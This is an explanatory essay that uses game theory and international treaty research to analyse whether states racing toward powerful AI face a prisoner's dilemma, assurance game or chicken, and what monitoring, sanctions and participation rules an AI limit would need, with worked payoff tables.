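# Which Game Are States Playing over Catastrophic AI Risk, and What Enforcement Would Limits Need?

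## Games, public goods and the three parts of enforcement

A frontier AI limit is an agreement among states to cap, slow or pause the development of the most capable AI systems. Such a limit could lower the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt every country, but it would require each government to hold back a technology that may bring wealth and military power, and to trust that its rivals are doing the same. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help work out when states would keep such an agreement and what it would take to make them.

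One camp holds that no state should slow down while its rival races, and US President Donald Trump has repeatedly made this case. ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that in September 2026 he worried about ceding America's edge over China and argued that winning would itself help with the risks. A day later, he dismissed the warnings of AI company heads and said the country must not lose the race, according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026). Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) reported that by November he was open to some guardrails, but not to rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

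*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes this argument and rejects it. According to the argument, if the United States stops while China continues, the United States falls behind in a contest for supremacy, so racing is the better choice even when both governments accept that the race could end in ruin.

The other camp thinks racing is self-defeating. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two assumptions that might lead the United States to race: that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states care most about survival. It argues that, on those same assumptions, a race makes war between great powers and the loss of control over AI more likely, so a state that wants to survive should prefer cooperation. The central question is how a state ranks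 four outcomes: both sides pause, both race, it races alone, or it pauses alone.

### The players and the dangers

The players are states, and in most of this literature there are two, the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues defend that simplification on the grounds that few countries have the necessary computing infrastructure and talent. Firms build the systems, so a state that promises to pause is promising that the companies on its territory will pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), a plan by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, deals with firms and governments separately. A single firm can let in outside evaluators and give them the same access as an employee. Firms in democracies can agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, though some of that needs government support to be legal. Governments can then try to coordinate with authoritarian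 governments, which raises the problem of verifying compliance.

"Catastrophic risk" here covers three dangers. The first is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human interests and nobody can stop it. The second is mass-casualty misuse, in which people use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance with a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers, which the race could cause if one state attacked to keep another from winning. The term excludes economic disruption, which Amodei also lists, and the undermining of liberal democracy, which Katzke and Futerman add. Loss of control matters most for which game states are playing, because a system nobody can stop threatens its developer as much as the developer's rival, so a state may have its own reasons not to race.

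### Four games in numbers

A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number for how much a player values the outcome overall. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. When every player is making a best response, the set of choices is called an equilibrium, and it is stable because nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Roussel and colleagues give the example of two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather be together than alone at their favorite. Both going to the same shop is an equilibrium, whichever shop it is. In other games, an equilibrium may not be good for any of the players.

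In the tables below, state A picks the row and state B picks the column. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. In the tables where states choose between racing and pausing, 4 is a state's best outcome and 1 is its worst.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a state likes racing alone best and pausing alone least:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
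| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. A does better by racing either way, so racing is a dominant strategy. B faces the same numbers, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, when each would have gotten 3 if both had paused.

Swapping the top two payoffs produces an assurance game, in which mutual restraint is worth 4 and racing alone is worth 3. A state might rank the outcomes this way if it thought that its own reckless project could destroy it and that winning was not worth the danger.

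| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better to pause if B pauses (4 against 3) and to race if B races (2 against 1). The game has two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race, and both states prefer the first. This game is also called the trust dilemma or the stag hunt, the latter after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong argue in Fortune (2026) that AI competition between the United States and China looks more like a stag hunt than a race. In their argument, the stag is partly the prevention of dangerous mistakes, a more modest goal than halting development.

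Chicken comes from swapping the bottom two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma instead. Racing alone is still the best outcome, but the worst is now for both states to race, perhaps because two hurried projects are far more dangerous than one.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

A's best response is to do the opposite of B. In each of the two equilibria, one state races while the other pauses. Each state wants to convince the other that it will never back down, but if both try, both may get a payoff of 1.

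A pure coordination problem involves no such threat. Suppose two states have to pick a format for reporting AI incidents to each other, and all that matters is that the formats match:

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both using X is an equilibrium, and so is both using Y. (Assurance, chicken and coordination games each have one more equilibrium, in which the players choose at random. With the numbers used here, the odds are even.)

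*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that applies game theory to AI safety, matches the prisoner's dilemma to capability races, chicken to brinkmanship, the stag hunt to the adoption of safe practices, and coordination games to standard-setting. Published models of the race differ in their payoffs. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma, while Katzke and Futerman find a trust dilemma.

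Writers use "coordination game" in different senses. Roussel and colleagues use it for an assurance game, in which both states prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone. The economist Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, a paper for a 1999 colloquium, uses it for any game in which every party wants to do what the others are doing, which includes both assurance games and the choice of a reporting format. An announcement is enough when states are choosing a format, because a state that has settled on one has no reason to lie about it. In the assurance table, however, a state that intends to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and only 2 if its rival races, so it gains by promising restraint it does not mean to deliver. Someone who calls AI restraint "just a coordination problem" may be overlooking that temptation.

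### Public goods and free riding

A public good benefits everyone, whether or not they helped provide it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. Protection from a global AI catastrophe is a public good because, if restraint by some states prevents the disaster, states that never restrained themselves are spared too. Free riding means taking the benefit while leaving others to provide it.

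Free riding between two states can take the form of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state starts with 2. A state that holds back loses 3, but its restraint gives 2 to each state, including itself. If both hold back, each ends with 2 + 4 − 3 = 3. If only one does, it ends with 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 and the free rider with 2 + 2 = 4. If neither does, each keeps 2. These are the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. With ten states, each act of restraint would give the group 20 in total, but the state that held back would still lose 3 and get back only 2.

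Barrett argues that the prisoner's dilemma crudely captures many problems of this kind between countries, from tuna fishing to the ozone layer, but warns against treating them as two-player games. When three or more states are involved and can renegotiate their treaties, it may be impossible to make full cooperation self-enforcing, meaning that states would keep to it without a higher authority to compel them.

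It matters how individual contributions to a public good combine. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a case that fits. Two tenants share a house that may be extremely flammable, and if it is, a candle in either apartment burns down the whole building, so one tenant's caution doesn't help if the other is careless. With an aggregate-effort good, the total contribution determines how much everyone gets. For example, the cleanliness of a lake depends on the waste from all the households around it, and each household that cuts back makes the water a little cleaner. With a single-best-effort good, only the largest contribution counts. When a street is on fire, one neighbor with a telephone can call the fire brigade for everybody, and a second call adds nothing.

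For AI, the answer depends partly on whether dangers add up. Safety resembles the flammable house if one uncontrolled system would ruin everyone and a second could do no further damage, and the lake if each additional project adds its own share of risk. Conitzer analyzes both extremes and suspects that AI falls somewhere between them.

The way contributions combine can also change the game. If the two-state example stays the same except that restraint brings no benefit unless both states practice it, mutual restraint still leaves each with 3. But a state that holds back alone now ends with 2 − 3 = −1, and its racing rival keeps only the 2 it started with. A state whose rival holds back therefore gets 3 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Free-riding no longer brings a gain, so the game is now an assurance game.

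### Monitoring, sanctions and participation

Enforcing an AI limit has three parts, which are monitoring, sanctions and participation. Monitoring means finding out whether the parties are keeping to the agreement. A sanction is any penalty that others impose on a state for breaking the agreement or refusing to join it. Participation concerns which states are in the agreement.

In an assurance game, monitoring can be enough without any threat of punishment. Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B pausing. From the assurance table, A expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* from pausing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Pausing has the higher expected payoff when *p* exceeds one half. The worse it is to pause alone, the more confidence A needs. If that outcome were worth −5 instead of 1, *p* would have to exceed seven eighths. Inspections or other evidence that B has paused can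 raise *p* above the threshold. If B also knows that A will see its choice and match it, B is choosing between payoffs of 4 and 2, so it will pause.

The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma gives 1 + 2*p* for pausing and 2 + 2*p* for racing, so racing is better by 1 whatever the value of *p*. Even with perfect proof that B has paused, A does better to race, because it gets 4 instead of 3. This holds for a one-shot game, which is played only once. When the players expect to meet again, information becomes useful because a state can respond to cheating in later rounds, and Barrett notes that this kind of reciprocity can sustain cooperation. In chicken, information can do harm. A does better to race whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to pause, so a state that reassures its rival that it will pause gives the rival a reason to race.

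A one-shot prisoner's dilemma needs sanctions. Suppose any state that races loses 2 as a penalty:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Pausing is now dominant, and any penalty above 1 would have the same effect. But whether a penalty deters racing also depends on how likely others are to notice the offense. If they catch a racing state half the time, a penalty of 2 has an expected penalty of only 1, which exactly cancels the gain from racing. A penalty of 10 would work with a detection rate only slightly above one in ten. Severe penalties are hard to use as a substitute for good monitoring, however, because they are hard to threaten credibly. Barrett explains that punishing another country usually hurts the countries that do the punishing, so the heavier the penalty, the less believable the threat. There is also no authority above states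 to carry out the punishment for them.

Participation is a separate problem because a treaty binds only its members. Barrett points out that a state can give notice and withdraw, and then has no duty to comply. If penalties fall on members that cheat but not on states that leave, a government that wants to race will leave. Two states that would each pause if the other did may also reconsider if a third is racing outside the agreement. The participation threshold is the number or set of states that must join before members gain from restraint. Sanctions on outsiders can help to reach it. Barrett observes that once enough countries belong and impose sanctions on those that do not, each remaining country prefers to join. Joining then resembles a coordination game, although supplying the public good may still be a prisoner's dilemma.

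Free riding can continue even when many countries sign a treaty. Negotiators can get every country to join by asking very little of each, and Barrett counts this as free riding too, because every party then supplies too little of the public good. An AI limit could fail in the same way if its cap were so high that no developer had to change its plans.

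## What theories of treaty design say each game requires

Political scientists and economists have long studied which treaties suit which games, mostly for trade, arms control and the environment. A treaty can fail because states never agree on its terms, or because they agree and then cheat. A design that helps with one problem may do nothing about the other.

### Coordination and collaboration

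In 1983, the political scientist Arthur Stein distinguished coordination from collaboration. States need to collaborate when they share an interest in an outcome but each would gain by cheating, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Their agreement has to spell out what counts as cheating and give each party a way to detect it. States need to coordinate when they mostly want to avoid making mismatched choices. Once they settle on a rule, no state gains by breaking it, so the agreement needs little policing.

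Two years later, Duncan Snidal compared coordination games with the prisoner's dilemma and pointed out that coordination can be hard too, because states may disagree about which rule to settle on. In the earlier example of incident reports, both formats were equally good for both states. Suppose instead that A's agencies already use format X and B's already use format Y:

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
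|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format Y | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Game theorists call this the battle of the sexes. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so neither state would break an agreement on either one. But A prefers X and B prefers Y, and each may hold out for its favorite.

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, call this a distribution problem and the temptation to cheat an enforcement problem. They argue that most issues involve both. To save the ozone layer, states had to decide how much each would cut and then make sure that everyone did. The relative importance of the two problems varies. If a first strike could paralyze an opponent, the fear of cheating would outweigh any dispute over how many weapons each side may keep. Cheating would also be the main concern with an AI limit if a state could gain a decisive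 lead through a breakout, a secret or sudden advance that violates the limit. If leads were small and easy to reverse, the harder problem might be deciding whose companies give up what.

Koremenos and colleagues measure an enforcement problem by how much states must value the future for cooperation to last. The discount factor, δ, is what a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth today. Suppose that both states in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 pause until one of them races, after which both race forever. A state that keeps pausing gets 3 in every period, worth 3/(1 − δ) today, while a state that races gets 4 once and 2 in every later period, worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Pausing is at least as good if δ is at least 0.5. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 4, δ would have to be at least 0.9.

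According to Koremenos and colleagues, states in most areas deal with each other often enough for this kind of reciprocity to be possible. Their analysis leaves out crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term ones. This omission is a serious gap for AI, because a state that expected a breakout to leave its rivals powerless would not expect them to punish it later.

### Fitting the treaty to the problem

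Koremenos and colleagues treat treaties as deliberate answers to problems between states. They describe a problem by how severe its distribution and enforcement difficulties are, how many states matter, how unequal those states are, and what they are uncertain about. A state may not know what others are doing, what others want, or how the world works (for example, how dangerous a technology is). They describe a treaty by its membership, the range of issues it covers, how far it centralizes tasks in one body, who controls its decisions, and how flexible it is.

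They then conjecture how each problem affects each feature, other things being equal. They did not derive these conjectures formally, although they point to related results that others have proved. The ones on membership, scope and centralization are:

| As this increases | Membership | Scope | Centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement problem | Narrower | Wider | More |
| Distribution problem | Broader | Wider | |
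| Number of states | | Wider, if interests differ more | More |
| Uncertainty about behavior | | | More |
| Uncertainty about preferences | Narrower | | |
| Uncertainty about the world | | | More |

One argument for narrow membership is that a larger treaty has more members who might violate it. If each member has a 5 percent chance of violating the treaty in a given year, independently of the others, a two-member treaty has about a 90 percent chance of a year without a violation. For a 20-member treaty, the chance is about 36 percent. If the honest members can punish a violator only by suspending their own cooperation, one unreliable member repeatedly interrupts cooperation for everyone.

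Demanding entry requirements also separate sincere members from insincere ones, because a government that means to cheat will hesitate to accept them. For an AI limit, letting inspectors into data centers before joining would be better evidence of a state's intentions than a signature. Broader membership helps with distribution problems, because a state that worries about falling behind one particular rival worries less when the gains are spread among many.

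Widening a treaty's scope can help states enforce it. In an example from Koremenos and colleagues, the United States resists domestic pressure for tariffs on European wine because it expects the Europeans to retaliate against American beef. A wider treaty can also compensate states that lose on one issue with gains on another. But each added issue makes the bargaining longer, gives some state a new chance to hold up the deal, and creates a risk that failure on one issue will spread to the rest.

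Centralized enforcement can leave punishment to the member states, while a central body collects information, judges whether a violation was deliberate, and tells the other members when retaliation is justified. The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention leaves enforcement to national laws and courts, and a central inspection system checks that states police their own firms. An AI limit could use the same arrangement, since it would also require governments to control companies.

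The advice to keep membership narrow conflicts with the weakest-link case, in which one reckless project can cause a catastrophe. A small group works best when it can keep the benefits to itself, so that outsiders have a reason to accept the obligations of joining. A military alliance can do this by declining to defend non-members. Koremenos and colleagues note that a treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals cannot, because countries outside it enjoy the same ozone layer. Protection from an AI catastrophe is just as hard to withhold, and in the weakest-link case an outsider could also cause the catastrophe despite the members' restraint. Such a limit would have a severe enforcement problem, which favors few members, but it would need to include every state capable of building a dangerous system.

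The conflict is milder if few states have that capability. If only the United States and China could build such systems, a treaty between them would be small and still cover every capable state, though it would have to grow as other states caught up. Members could also widen the treaty's scope to include a benefit they can withhold from outsiders, such as access to advanced chips, which would give outsiders a reason to join.

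### Why a stable treaty may be small

Barrett's model of a self-enforcing agreement shows what a treaty can achieve without such additions. States first decide whether to join. Members then choose what is best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. The treaty is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose there are 20 identical states. Each state that restrains itself loses 10 and gives 3 to every state, including itself. Its net loss is 7, so without a treaty no state restrains itself. If *k* states join a treaty, each member's restraint gives the members 3*k* in total at a loss of 10, so they restrain themselves only if *k* is at least 4.

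| Number of members | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 19 | 47 | 57 |
| 20 | 50 | – |

With four members, each gets 12 − 10 = 2. If one leaves, restraint is no longer worthwhile for the other three, so they stop, and the state that left gets 0. So all four stay. A fifth state would get 5 by joining, but it already gets 12 as an outsider, so it stays out. The only stable treaty that achieves anything therefore has four members. Their four acts of restraint, each worth 60 to the world and costing 10, yield a net 200. If all 20 states restrained themselves, the net total would be 1,000.

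The four members stay because any departure would trigger a collapse. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, describes this as an implicit carrot and stick. Members do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, although doing less also hurts those who remain.

Higher stakes can make the treaty achieve a smaller share of the possible gains. If each act of restraint gave every state only 0.6, the stable treaty would have 17 members and yield 34 out of a possible 40. If each act gave every state 6, restraint would be worthwhile with only two members, and all other states would free ride. The treaty would then yield 220 out of a possible 2,200. Finus and McGinty (2015) call this the paradox of cooperation: stable agreements achieve little just when cooperation would matter most.

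How many countries join a treaty depends on the model's assumptions. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports that at most three join in a standard version with linear and quadratic payoffs. But the coalition can be larger when members also choose how long their agreement lasts. If too few countries join, the members may sign only a short deal, hoping to attract more later. Short deals discourage investment, which makes staying out less attractive. Finus and McGinty drop the assumption that states are identical and find that differences in costs and benefits can help cooperation. Their result may matter for AI, where a few states have most of the capacity to build frontier systems.

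A treaty could also say that it takes effect only if enough states join. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* examines why states that want to free ride would accept such a clause, using a game in which they choose the minimum before deciding whether to sign. In the 20-state example, a clause requiring all 20 would make every state's signature decisive, so each would get 50 by joining and 0 by refusing. But if 19 states signed and one refused, the 19 could get 47 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A state that expected this would refuse and get 57. The clause would be more credible if restraint by 19 states were worthless, as in the weakest-link case.

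Barrett and Harstad disagree about whether states that have joined a treaty will cheat. Barrett (1998) concludes that the real constraint on cooperation is deterring free riders, not enforcing compliance. The worst a member can do is behave like an outsider, so Barrett reasons that a punishment big enough to stop states from leaving will also stop smaller violations. Harstad thinks compliance can be harder to secure than participation, because a state that cheats benefits from the others' restraint until they notice.

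In the 20-state example, whether a member gains by cheating depends on how quickly others detect it. A member that openly leaves the four-member treaty gets 0. A member that secretly stops restraining itself gets 9 in each period, because the other three keep restraining themselves, while an honest member gets 2. If discovery ends the treaty permanently and the discount factor is 0.95, a member gains more by cheating than by complying if the cheating stays hidden for five periods or more. Barrett's reasoning therefore holds for violations that others can see as quickly as a withdrawal, which might not include secret AI development.

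### Appeals, punishment and tipping

Barrett's *Coordination vs. voluntarism and enforcement in sustaining international environmental cooperation* (2016) uses simple models to compare three ways treaties try to change what states do: appealing to states to act in the common interest, having members punish free riders, and coordinating states' behavior. Barrett finds that states struggle to cooperate voluntarily and to enforce agreements, but coordinate relatively easily.

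An appeal for restraint does not change the payoffs. A state that restrains itself gives up 10 and gets back 3, whatever the others do. If states follow their own interests, none will restrain itself, and the total payoff is 0.

In principle, a penalty of more than 7 for each free rider would make restraint worthwhile for every state, and the total would reach 1,000. But suppose that each of the other 19 states loses 1 when it takes part in punishing. Once a state has refused restraint, each of the 19 would rather save the 1 and leave the punishing to the others. Koremenos and colleagues make the general point that a treaty can rely on sanctions by its members only if the members have an incentive to apply them.

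To create a coordination game, negotiators have to change what they ask states to do. Suppose they replace direct limits on AI development with a cruder rule, such as a technical standard for AI chips. Each state that adopts the standard loses 10 and gives every state, including itself, only 2. Adopters do not trade chips with non-adopters, and a state loses 1 for each state it cannot trade with. If *m* other states have adopted the standard, a state gets 2(*m* + 1) − 10 − (19 − *m*) by adopting it and 2*m* − *m* by refusing. Adopting is better if *m* is at least 14.

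This is a tipping game. If nobody has adopted the standard, no state wants to be first. Once 14 have adopted it, every other state wants to follow. When all 20 have adopted it, each gets 30, while a state that dropped out would get only 19. The total is 600, well short of 1,000 but three times the four-member treaty's total. Barrett accepts that coordination may fall short of the ideal, but argues that it nearly always works better than the alternatives.

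Barrett complains in his climate policy slides, *The Paris Agreement*, that negotiators have repeatedly treated climate change as a prisoner's dilemma and relied on voluntary contributions. He credits the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, with coordinating behavior instead. *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2017) shows why negotiators might resist switching to coordination. The prisoner's dilemma offers a better outcome in theory, though states cannot sustain it, and many groups in the experiment kept choosing that game.

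Tipping is difficult because everyone refusing is also an equilibrium, so at least 15 of the 20 states have to adopt the standard more or less together. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good creates, at best, a coordination game. Trade linkage also works only on states that need the trade. In the example, a country that made all its own chips would lose nothing from the broken links and would save 8 by refusing the standard. That country could be the one whose participation in an AI limit mattered most.

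A related tactic is to split a treaty up. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recommends separate but linked agreements for different gases and industries, each with the enforcement that suits it. A single agreement on everything is only as enforceable as its weakest part. States can separate their obligations and still link the penalties, so splitting a treaty is compatible with the conjecture that harder enforcement calls for wider scope. For example, they could negotiate chip sales, training runs and incident reports separately but make access to chips depend on compliance with all three agreements.

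### What a good compliance record proves

The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties, and that punishment has little to do with it. If so, the worry about enforcement may be misplaced. In their view, which critics call managerial, violations usually result from ambiguous wording, a government's lack of capacity, or social and economic changes beyond its control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Sanctions work mostly against weak countries, and retaliation over a minor breach may start a cycle that does more harm than the breach did.

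Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but argue that it proves little, because states choose which treaties to make. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras in her district make no more mistakes after a 75 percent cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsing is useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music. To judge a treaty's record, one first has to know its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

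Their model of a trade agreement shows why deeper cuts need stronger punishment. Two states would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without a treaty, and if one violates the treaty, both return to high tariffs for some time. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, a threat of two periods of high tariffs can support a 5 percent cut, but even a threat of permanent high tariffs cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The violator has to lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained by cheating, which may be more or less than the harm it did to the other side.

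Which side is right depends largely on the game. Chayes and Chayes argue that a high chance of discovery deters cheating even when sanctions are unlikely. That is true in an assurance game but not in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where information alone does not stop a state from racing. But sanctions can help even in an assurance game. Barrett points out in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* that a country may refuse to cut emissions without assurance that others will do the same, and enforcement can provide that assurance.

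Downs and colleagues' argument implies that if an AI limit were at first too high to affect anyone's plans, years of compliance would be weak evidence of how developers would behave once they reached it. Barrett adds that both sides of the dispute neglect participation. Governments that dislike a demanding treaty can stay out of it, and their absence does not appear in its compliance record.

### A long future makes bargaining harder

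In 1998, the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that the patience that helps states enforce agreements can also make agreements harder to reach. States choose an arrangement before they have to enforce it, and the longer they expect it to last, the more reason they have to bargain hard over its terms. Koremenos and colleagues adopt this view and expect bargaining to be difficult when states care about the future and the possible agreements differ a lot.

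Suppose two states are choosing between two versions of an AI limit. Each state would get 4 a year under its preferred version and 2 a year under its rival's, and both get 0 until they sign. Holding out for *k* years and then winning is better than giving in now if δ^*k* is more than one half, where δ is the discount factor. If δ is 0.5, waiting even one year brings no gain. If δ is 0.95, a state would wait up to 13 years for its rival to give in. Yet in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a δ of 0.5 was barely enough to keep both states pausing, and 0.95 was ample.

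The standoff would be shorter if delay were dangerous. If the risks of racing lowered each state's payoff by 4 for every year without an agreement, a state with a δ of 0.95 would be willing to hold out for at most five years. Governments that take catastrophic risk seriously should therefore haggle less. But each state would still prefer the other to give in first, and five years is a long time in AI development.

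Shorter agreements lower the stakes. Koremenos and colleagues note that commodity agreements typically run for five to seven years before states have to renegotiate them. The drawback, according to Harstad, is that countries invest less in green technology before climate talks, because those that can cut emissions cheaply get smaller allowances. If an AI limit came up for renewal every few years, a state might similarly avoid reducing its dependence on frontier systems for fear of getting a lower cap in the next round.

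The table below shows what these theories imply for each game. The entries for chicken follow from its payoffs. A mutual pause is not an equilibrium in that game, so it needs penalties even though a mutual race is the worst outcome for both states.

| Game | Monitoring | Sanctions | Participation | Central authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Quick enough for others to respond before cheating pays | Must cost violators more than they gain, and must also reach states that leave or stay out | Likely to stop at a small group unless outsiders face a cost | An inspector and judge of violations that can also organize penalties |
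| Assurance game | The main requirement, because each state needs evidence that the others are pausing | Often unnecessary, but can add reassurance | Every state whose racing would make the others race | A trusted source of information, with no need for power to punish |
| Chicken | Risky without penalties, because proof that a rival will pause invites racing | Must make racing alone worse than a mutual pause | All the rivals that could race | A mediator, plus a judge of violations |
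| Pure coordination | Very little | None | Open to all, since states gain by matching | A forum for choosing and announcing a standard |
| Battle of the sexes | Very little | None | May require compensation for states that accept their less favored terms | A forum for bargaining and revising the terms |
| Tipping game | Enough to tell which states meet the standard | Trade restrictions on outsiders, which lapse once everyone joins | A critical mass that moves together | A body that organizes joint entry and certifies members |

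## One-shot models of the race between two powers

Which of these games describes AI depends on how states rank the outcomes of a race. Several researchers have tried to derive that ranking from simpler quantities, such as the value of winning and the chance of disaster. Most of their models are one-shot, and each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

### Cutting corners to finish first

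*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

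If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(*en*), where *n* is the number of teams, or full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 percent risk. Halving the enmity, *e*, to 0.5 removes the risk for two teams.

Knowing more about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with μ at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk of disaster is zero if neither knows anything about capabilities, about 33 percent if each knows only its own, and about 42 percent if each knows both. A leader that learns its rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. This complicates the case for inspections. Inspectors would mainly check whether a state was keeping its promise, not how good its engineers were, but an inspection might reveal both.

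Every team in this model races, and the only choice is how carefully. Later models ask whether a state would hold back at all.

### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models the race with four quantities. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose between a cautious pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI and get the first-mover payoff, *A*, while the other gets a smaller payoff, *B*, from using the technology later.

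If both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. Acceleration by either country also costs both of them *c*, which represents the expected harm from misuse, loss of control or war. These assumptions give the following expected payoffs:

| | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
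|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* for each | Country 1: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c*; Country 2: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* |
| Country 1 accelerates | Country 1: (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c*; Country 2: *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* for each |

If Country 2 is cautious, accelerating raises Country 1's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), so Country 1 gains from accelerating only if this amount is greater than the cost *c* that accelerating brings about. If Country 2 accelerates, both countries bear *c* whatever Country 1 does, so Country 1 gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating, at no extra cost.

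A mutual race is therefore always an equilibrium. If (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) exceeds *c*, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is below *c*, the game is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. Chicken would require *c* to be negative, which would mean that reckless development benefited everyone.

For example, let *A* be 10, *B* be 2 and *x* be 0.3. The gain from a better chance of being first is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If *c* is 1, the payoffs are:

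| | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 is cautious | 6, 6 | 3.4, 6.6 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 6.6, 3.4 | 5, 5 |

Accelerating is better either way (6.6 against 6, and 5 against 3.4), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Raising *c* to 2 takes 1 from every payoff except those for mutual caution:

| | Country 2 is cautious | Country 2 accelerates |
|---|---|---|
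| Country 1 is cautious | 6, 6 | 2.4, 5.6 |
| Country 1 accelerates | 5.6, 2.4 | 4, 4 |

A country now prefers to be cautious if it is confident enough that its rival will be. Let *p* be the probability that the rival is cautious. A country always gains 1.6 by accelerating, and it loses an extra *c* only if the rival is cautious, because the world would otherwise have stayed safe. Caution is therefore better when *pc* exceeds 1.6. If *c* is 2, *p* must be above 80 percent, so a country that has only just come to see the race as too dangerous still needs very good evidence that its rival will be cautious. If *c* rises to 16, any *p* above 10 percent is enough.

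### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which countries choose repeatedly and AGI may arrive in any round, with probability *q*. In rounds when it does not arrive, countries still earn returns from ordinary AI progress, and a country earns *g* more when both are cautious than when it alone accelerates.

If each country picks one policy and keeps it until AGI arrives, mutual caution is an equilibrium when

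*q*[(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < (1 − *q*)*g*.

With *q* at 0.1 and *c* at 1, *g* has to be above about 0.07, so a small commercial reward for caution would be enough even in what was a prisoner's dilemma. Conversely, with *c* at 2, mutual caution breaks down if accelerating alone earns as little as 0.05 more per round, because ordinary profits add up over the average of nine rounds before AGI arrives.

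Cooperation becomes easier if countries can respond to each other. Suppose both are cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good, and that ordinary returns are the same at either pace. The country that accelerates first gains 1.6 only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival reacts, but AGI brings the cost *c* whenever it arrives. Caution is therefore stable if *c* is greater than 1.6*q*. When *c* is 1, this holds if *q* is below 62.5 percent.

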